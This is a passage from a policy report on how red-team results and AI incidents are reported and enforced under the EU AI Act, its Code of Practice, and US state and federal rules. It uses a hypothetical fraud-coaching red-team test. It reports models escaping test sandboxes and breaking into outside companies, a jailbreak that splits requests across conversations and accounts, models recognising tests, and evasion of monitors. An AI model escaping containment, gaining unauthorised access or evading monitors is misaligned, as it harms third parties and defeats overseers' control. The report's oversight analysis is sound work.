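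If this counts as serious harm to property, the initial report is due by 23 October. If Larkfield has not resolved the incident, the next report is due within four weeks. If it completes its corrective measures on 1 December, the final report is due by 30 January 2028. Larkfield probably also has to update its Model Report, because the repair that supported its decision to launch has failed.

It is unclear whether €60,000 is enough to make an incident "serious", because the Code does not define the term by an amount of money or a number of victims. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the incident rules for high-risk AI systems but does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models. There is also little practice elsewhere to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted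 such reporting requirements by July 2025.

Companies therefore have considerable room to decide which incidents to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly.

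In the second example, Larkfield tests the same model's hacking skills in April, before launch. The model escapes the test environment, enters a parcel company's network and copies customer files. This looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days, but the Act may not cover it because the model is not yet on the market.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) raises this doubt about the model OpenAI was testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's case was reportable but that future cases may not be. The Code is clearer for signatories, because its incident commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) takes this to include the time before deployment. Larkfield should therefore report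 within five days. If it did not, the AI Office could point to the broken commitment but might struggle to show that Larkfield had also broken the law.

If a firewall stops the model before it reaches the parcel company, the Code calls this a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline. Signatories must take them into account when identifying risks, and a near miss may be a reason to reassess the Framework or update a Model Report. A later incident report can also include data on near misses that seem connected to that incident. Before launch there is no Model Report to update, so the AI Office might not hear of the escape until 1 June, and only if Larkfield considers it relevant enough to include.

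The two events are treated very differently, although the model behaved the same way in both and the only difference was the firewall. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making near misses reportable and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests testing legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

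The definition of a near miss is so broad that it could include every successful attack in a red-team exercise, since a criminal might have done the same. Larkfield would then have hundreds to report from one month of testing, and the important case could get lost among them. A workable rule might cover only cases in which a model acted, or tried to act, outside its test environment, or in which a safeguard failed during real use. Ordinary test results would stay in the Model Report.

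### Companies outside the Code

A company that has not signed the Code must still notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, keep the Annex XI file, provide it on request and report serious incidents without undue delay. It does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report on launch day or an update every six months. The Code's incident-reporting deadlines of two to 15 days do not bind it either, though the AI Office could use them to judge what counts as undue delay.

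Such a company might still write something close to a Model Report, because it has to justify its own way of complying with the Act. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

xAI, which has signed only the safety chapter, has accepted the Model Report and the incident deadlines. The European Commission says that it must demonstrate compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties in another way.

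### What the public sees and what stays secret

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report gives a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. A signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

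For Larkfield's fraud test, a summary might be one sentence saying that testers obtained some help with fraud and that the company has since added safeguards. That would satisfy a curious customer but be of little use to a researcher who wanted to check the claim. After an incident, the public may get even less, because the Code does not require companies to publish their incident reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out.

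The AI Office can see much more because Article 78 of the Act protects what companies submit. The Commission and others who apply the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The Code confirms that Article 78 covers the reports signatories send.

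This protection removes a developer's best excuse for an incomplete report. Larkfield can explain to the AI Office exactly how its fraud filter works without revealing it to competitors or the gang. The main exception is national security law, which might require an American developer to black out parts of a test on nuclear weapons. The AI Office would then have to judge that risk with less evidence than it has for other risks.

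Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

The Code sets no clear period for keeping the raw logs. Larkfield could keep a careful description of its 30,400 attempts and delete the conversations. The AI Office could then not draw new samples or recalculate the success rate with a better grader. GovAI recommends that legislators specify which data developers must preserve. For red-teaming, that should include every prompt and reply for at least as long as the model is on sale.

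### A model entry for one test

The Code lists what a Model Report must contain but gives no layout for reporting an individual red-team test. The following entry shows what Larkfield could submit, assuming it has identified this kind of fraud as a systemic risk. Some fields, such as the grader's error rates, go beyond what the Code explicitly requires.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Live coaching for callers who pretend to be bank staff |
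| Risk | Fraud on a systemic scale, because many gangs could use the chatbot on thousands of calls at once |
| Adversary | Four people with no programming skills, a few thousand euros and several weeks |
| Versions | Finished chatbot with all filters on, and helpful-only version, both from the snapshot of 2 April 2027 |
| Time | 5 to 30 April: six business days to prepare, ten to attack, four to grade |
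| Team | Two engineers, two experienced testers and a former bank fraud investigator |
| Access | Chain of thought, filter rules, standing instructions and earlier test results |
| Attacks on the finished chatbot | 400 conversations by hand; 300 automated variations on each of 100 requests, all within single conversations |
| Elicitation | Highest reasoning setting; role-play, split requests and changes of language; helpful-only version for comparison |
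| Definition of success | A reply that would help the gang keep a suspicious customer on the telephone, including a partial answer |
| Main result | Live coaching on the eighth day of attacks, after a tester split the request across several conversations |
| Success rate per attempt | About 1.3% of 30,400 attempts produced a dangerous reply (95% interval: 0.8% to 2.1%) |
| Success rate per request | The grader flagged replies to 40 of the program's 100 requests, before expert review |
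| Helpful-only version | A complete script and live coaching at the first request |
| Human baseline | Good answers to 20 typical customer questions: novices with a search engine 6, helpful-only version 18, finished chatbot with split requests 15 |
| Grading | The investigator read all 500 replies that the automated grader flagged and confirmed 120; she found nine dangerous replies in a random 1,000 of the 29,900 it passed |
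| Grader's accuracy | Estimated sensitivity 31%, specificity 98.7% |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | Mentions in the chain of thought in 3% of conversations by hand and 11% of automated attempts |
| Reason for stopping | End of the ten planned days, with one open lead: spreading requests across several accounts |
| Repairs | Further safety training, and a filter that reads a user's recent conversations together and links accounts with the same payment card or device |
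| Retest, 10 to 21 May | No success in 60 attempts with split requests, half of them across linked accounts; upper limit about 5% |
| Side effect | Refusal of 3 out of 20 harmless requests from bank training departments |
| Samples | Five random conversations by hand, five random automated attempts, and the full record of the eighth day |
| Remaining weakness | A gang with separate cards and devices might still avoid the filter |
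| Reason for going ahead | Each new account costs the gang time and money, and Larkfield checks new accounts for similar requests |
| When this reasoning fails | Someone obtains live coaching from the released chatbot, or Larkfield adds a voice feature |
| Who approved it | Chief risk officer, 28 May 2027 |

An official can see from this entry that Larkfield's retest had only 60 attempts and did not include a gang with separate cards and devices, although Larkfield already knew that such a gang might defeat its filter. The AI Office could ask for that test and for the records of all 60 attempts.

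## What the AI Office can do with the results

Larkfield doesn't need permission to launch its model on 1 June 2027. Its chief risk officer has decided that the remaining risk of fraud is acceptable, and the Model Report gives her reasons. The AI Office reviews that decision. It can ask questions, test the model itself and, in the worst case, have the model taken off the EU market, but the chatbot stays on sale unless the Office steps in. Some of these powers formally belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

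### Questions first

An official who reads Larkfield's entry on live coaching will probably start by asking informally why the retest left out a gang with separate cards and devices. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls such "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". The AI Office had held them with developers for a year when its enforcement powers began, and it may use those powers if the dialogues are not enough. Larkfield could settle the matter by running 300 more attempts with separate cards and devices. If they all failed, the upper limit on that attack's success rate would be about 1%.

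Informal questions work less well when a company is stalling. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating formal powers, all backed by fines. The AI Office can demand documents, run tests, and issue orders. The scientific panel can prompt it to use these powers.

| Article | What it allows | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | A question about compliance, or a request from the scientific panel |
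| 90 | The panel sends a "qualified alert" | A majority of the panel sees a risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The documents are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission requires the provider to act | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | A breach of the provider's duties, including a refusal to supply information or access |

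Under Article 91, Larkfield would have to hand over its records of the 60 attempts. An incomplete or misleading answer could bring a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the scientific panel's 60 members for an alert, so 31 must agree. Any member may start preparing one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the alert must identify the provider and set out the facts and reasons. Before issuing an alert, the panel can ask the European Commission to send a developer an Article 91 request for evidence if the member leading a task has the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or sees a risk to confidential data.

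The majority rule protects developers from an alert by a few experts, but it could also delay a justified one. If five specialists in biological weapons saw a danger in a model, they would have to persuade 26 colleagues, most of whom work in other fields.

### When the Commission tests the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to run its own tests on a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do this either to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents obtained under Article 91 are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

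Before asking for access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. Larkfield's testers could explain there why they stopped before resolving a lead. The dialogue could make an evaluation unnecessary or help officials decide where to begin one. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for refusing.

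The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the practical rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This may include access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its source code and the computers that run it. Testers may also get permission to inspect and change the state of the system while they use it.

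At Larkfield, this would put the Commission's testers on equal terms with the internal red team. They could use the helpful-only version, read the filter rules and go straight to the unfinished attack with several accounts. The Commission may also set a minimum connection speed. Otherwise a developer could formally grant access but make it too slow to run 30,000 attempts.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Larkfield could read the testers' prompts, it could block those attacks during the test, and it would learn what the Commission suspected. But logs help a developer notice when someone steals or misuses a model, so switching them off is riskier for a helpful-only version than for the finished chatbot. The Commission's testers would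 also have to keep careful records of their own, because Larkfield could not check a disputed result against its logs.

### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may choose them through a public call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. They must declare their interests, protect confidential information and remain independent throughout the appointment.

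When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider. It must also consider contracts with the provider under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission.

These criteria will be awkward to apply, because the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, got much of their experience by working with developers. The regulation only tells the Commission to take contracts with developers into account, so these evaluators are not automatically excluded. If the Commission were strict, it might have to rely on academics who have never attacked a frontier model with employee-level access, but Larkfield could complain about a lenient choice on the grounds that the Commission had sent a competitor's contractor.

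A provider may object to an expert, giving its reasons. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard is demanding, so Larkfield would find it hard to delay a test by challenging one expert after another.

### Orders, commitments and fines

Larkfield went ahead on the grounds that opening extra accounts would take a gang time and money. That reason would look weak if the Commission's experts opened four accounts with four prepaid cards and obtained live coaching within two days.

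Under Article 93, the Commission could require Larkfield to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold another structured dialogue first. If Larkfield offered to check the identity of anyone who opens several accounts, the Commission could make that commitment legally binding and declare that it saw no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them by offering to change their behaviour. This would be much quicker than years of litigation, but the commitment would have to be specific, because nobody could enforce a promise to "continue improving safeguards".

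Withdrawing a model also has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. If the fault lies in how the company tests, the next model may have the same problem.

In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest the EU has to a veto before launch. To use it against Larkfield in May, the Commission would need evidence by then, but it might have only the company's Framework and notification. A whistleblower from the red team could supply the missing evidence.

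A fine requires a longer procedure. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and the Commission can withhold particular documents even from them. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but can reopen it if the provider gave misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

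The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum is proportionately heavier for smaller companies. If Larkfield had a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

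The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Larkfield therefore has good reason to keep its raw logs, because its tests of April 2027 could still matter in 2037.

### Review or prior approval

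According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), notified bodies, organisations that must be independent of the provider, assess high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, and market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. Providers of some high-risk systems need a notified body's certificate before they can sell them, but providers of foundation models do not.

Under prior approval, Larkfield would send in its Model Report and wait for a decision before launching the chatbot. It would lose money each week that officials spent on an unanswered question, so it would have a strong reason to answer quickly. After a launch, the public carries the risk while Larkfield looks for the answer, and officials have to justify interrupting a service that people already use. Approval would also keep the chatbot off the market in doubtful cases. If Larkfield's 60 attempts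 were too few to show that the repair worked, it would have to run more before the launch.

Approval makes most sense for models that a developer cannot withdraw after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the Commission can order a recall but cannot delete the copies. The Next Web gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled in July 2026 as the largest model with openly available weights.

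The first argument for review over approval is that no official standard specifies how many days a chatbot must resist a qualified team. An authority that approved models would have to invent a standard for each one, and the public might mistake its approval for a guarantee. Larkfield could also defend itself after a fraud by pointing to its certificate. Under review, the company that knows the model best remains responsible for the decision.

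Requiring approval before launch would also create a queue. A small staff would have to examine every model, including those that pose little new danger, and might start approving them as a matter of routine. The authority would have to review models after launch anyway, because attackers keep finding new methods.

For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, review is more practical than approval at present, because the developer can restrict the chatbot within hours. Review works badly if officials receive the report on launch day. A compulsory gap of, say, four weeks between report and launch would give them time to object without requiring them to approve anything. The case for approval is much stronger for models with open weights, because their release can't be undone.

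### The first requests

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Some outlets give the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

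The number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is less clear. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* attributes the figure of more than 30 companies to a separate set of requests about copyright. The safety questions probably went to a smaller group, since only some of these companies make models with systemic risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the AI Office's safety questions in two speeches in October. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under security, the AI Office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

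### The laboratory incidents

Several developers' models had reached real computer systems during testing or internal use. The following table draws on reports by Soares, Constantin and Euractiv.

| Developer | What happened | What the AI Office heard from the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Agents targeted the software registry RubyGems; OpenAI could not confirm that they tried to exploit a flaw | No formal report by 18 September |
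| OpenAI, July 2026 | Two models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | A notification |
| OpenAI, date not given | Agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum | Accounts conflict |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | A Claude model reached the internet in a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations | Notice before publication, according to a Commission official |
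| Google, disclosed on 18 September 2026 | A Gemini model guessed credentials and entered three companies' systems in a hacking test, believing them to be within its scope | Unclear |

The evidence that Anthropic notified the Commission is weak. It comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. If that is right, Benifei's complaint about learning of the Hugging Face attack from a blog was true of Parliament but not of the Commission.

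Euractiv wrote in September that OpenAI had not reported the incident involving the German website. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. The two accounts may differ because OpenAI filed late. Nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil, given that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

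The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily given the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

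The next step may be formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, publicly known enforcement of the safety rules had therefore not gone beyond requests under Article 91.

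### Models that are not yet on the market

The Commission's case against the two companies may depend on whether the Act applies to models in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a developer that lets a model escape in a test has failed to manage a risk it was already responsible for.

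However, the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, as MLex (2026) points out. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack counts as such testing. The attack took place in the real world, but "real-world testing" suggests a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its models inside. If an accidental escape counts, the exemption ends when the model gets out. If it does not, a developer that planned a careful trial outside the laboratory would, oddly, have more duties than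 one whose model escaped through poor containment.

The OpenAI case makes the question harder. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a combination of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful, unreleased model. The Commission would have a stronger case regarding Sol because it was OpenAI's flagship at the time, but OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

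The Commission may still be able to act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Pandit suggests examining whether the companies kept their commitments under the Code of Practice, which both have signed and which covers a model's whole life. The AI Office could also ask how OpenAI contains the models it already sells during testing. If OpenAI tests them in the same environment, the escape would be evidence about products that the Act plainly covers.

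None of this would help against a company outside the Code that tested an unreleased model in a separate laboratory. Lawmakers and legal experts are therefore debating whether to extend the Act to the testing phase. Until a court rules or lawmakers amend the Act, a developer that receives an order about an unreleased model has serious grounds to challenge the order.

### Who does the work

In a parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's figure of 36 a month later may reflect departures or a different way of counting.

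Suppose the AI Office wanted to repeat a test the size of Larkfield's, which took five people 20 business days, for each of the four main risks. If five developers each released three major models a year, the tests would take 6,000 working days (15 models × 4 risks × 100 days). Forty people who each work 220 days a year provide 8,800 working days, so the tests would take up about two thirds of the unit's time. The same people must also read reports, follow up incidents and write guidance, and few of them are likely to be experts in both biological weapons and hacking.

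Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although supervising general-purpose models includes more than safety.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and would support its work on testing and evaluation. He can help the Office decide which tests are worth repeating.

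The Office has too few people to repeat every test. It could read every Model Report but repeat only one test per model, chosen after the report arrives. Larkfield would then have to prepare every test, including those for fraud and hacking, as if the Office were going to check it.

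## How the United States, the United Kingdom and China collect test results

Suppose Larkfield offered its chatbot in Los Angeles, London and Shanghai as well as in the EU. California would not ask for Larkfield's fraud tests. The British government might want to test the model itself but could not require Larkfield to allow it. The Chinese internet regulator would expect test results before launch. The rules differ in who designs the test, who runs it, what the authority receives and what the authority may do next.

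### The American order of 2023

The United States began requiring companies to report red-team results almost two years before the EU's rules began to apply. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

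Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or finding software flaws, but had nothing to report on dangers they had not tested for.

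While NIST was preparing its guidance, the think tank IAPS advised it to focus on test outcomes instead of prescribing techniques, and to define the different kinds of red-teaming. IAPS also recommended "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate persistent, well-resourced attackers.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Voluntary testing continued. The government had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after the order, and in 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

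### What California and New York require

Two US states have since passed laws that require reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of the two laws as substantially identical.

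California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Larkfield's next model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it could use several times as much computing before California's law applied. Even then, Larkfield's turnover of €200 million would exempt it from most of these duties.

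A large developer has four main duties under SB 53:

- It publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.
- With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.
- It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
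- It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority within 24 hours.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The gang's theft of €60,000 from Larkfield's users would fall far short of this.

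The developer designs and runs the tests. Delaney and colleagues point out that the two states require companies to describe their safety practices and follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises 20 days of red-teaming and stops after 10 therefore risks a penalty, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" faces much less risk. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, although publishing the frameworks at least lets outsiders see how vague those promises are.

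California's definition of an incident is narrower than the EU's in some ways. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm that the law defines as catastrophic. If Larkfield's model escaped a test and copied a parcel company's customer files, the Code of Practice would probably require a report within five days, but SB 53 might not require one. However, even if nobody was harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls, if this substantially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Because of that last condition, ordinary red-team findings do not have to be reported as incidents.

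New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a company of Alphabet's size than either state's fine.

### Reports on models used only inside the company

California's quarterly summary covers the danger from a company's internal use of its models, which the EU's Model Report may reveal too late. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside, because employees may use a helpful-only version and the model may be able to reach the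 company's code, training computers and safety tests.

SB 53 does not specify what the summary should contain. Two papers from April 2026 suggest what to include, and both are meant to help companies comply with the Code of Practice as well as the state laws.

Delaney and colleagues distinguish between the danger of a model misbehaving on its own and that of an employee misusing or stealing one. For each, the company would report evidence of means, motive and opportunity.

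| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaving on its own | Skill at AI research and software engineering; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour in honeypot tests; records of cheating and other misbehaviour | The model's permissions; how well monitoring withstands attack |
| Employee misusing or stealing a model | How much more help it gives than public models; resistance to jailbreaks | Security vetting; records of violations | How many people have access at each level; logs and other barriers |

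Red-team results could appear in several of these cells. For example, OpenAI's honeypot test of Astra is evidence about motive, and an attack on the system that monitors a model's actions is evidence about opportunity.

A model needs means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm, so a company could argue that its model is safe because it lacks one of them. The argument that the model lacks the skill may be convincing today but will no longer hold when the model improves. The argument that it lacks a motive is hard to support with a test that the model can detect. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on permissions and barriers that the company can test directly, but it becomes harder to maintain as staff give models more of their work.

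*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) organises the report as questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. These include whether models work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model consistently fool its monitors. A company could answer many of these in a sentence or two, and a regulator could compare the answers with those from the previous quarter.

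The papers differ on which models to include. Delaney and colleagues define internal use as the use of unreleased models, or of released ones that employees use with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. Charnock and colleagues define it by the task. If Larkfield used its unchanged public chatbot to write training data for the next model, Charnock's definition would clearly cover it, but Delaney's might not. Charnock's is probably better for this purpose, because a fault in the public model could spread to its successor, but it would also bring far more routine work into the report.

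Both papers propose keeping some information from the public. Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex on insider threats, since describing the barriers in detail would help a thief. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying the publication of sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that these measures cannot protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, but argue that finding a bad practice early is in the company's interest too.

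Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, a period that could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to file a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under that rule, the state could at least learn of the model before the public did.

In the EU, it is less clear that the Act covers internal use. The Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and the Model Report must describe how the model has helped to develop or evaluate other models.

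### Voluntary testing with the federal government

The U.S. government designs and runs its own tests under voluntary agreements with AI developers. The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

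*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. An interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security carries them out under the center's supervision. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result.

A month later, Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing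 or approval of new models.

It is harder to train a model to do well on a classified benchmark, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are good or the threshold is set correctly. Developers may learn the results only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is dangerous but not which weakness to fix.

The administration has also kept the voluntary framework secret, although publishing its rules on access and confidentiality need not reveal any attack. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies that expected to be tested could therefore influence the rules, while other researchers and most American allies could not read them.

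The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

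The testing center has also become less open. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An Associated Press investigation in November found that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). It also found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Outsiders therefore have little chance of noticing if political pressure affects a result.

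On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Code of Practice divides responsibilities in a similar way, but under the accord companies report to their own boards, not to an authority. Meta has signed the accord but not the Code. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

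### Proposals for a federal law

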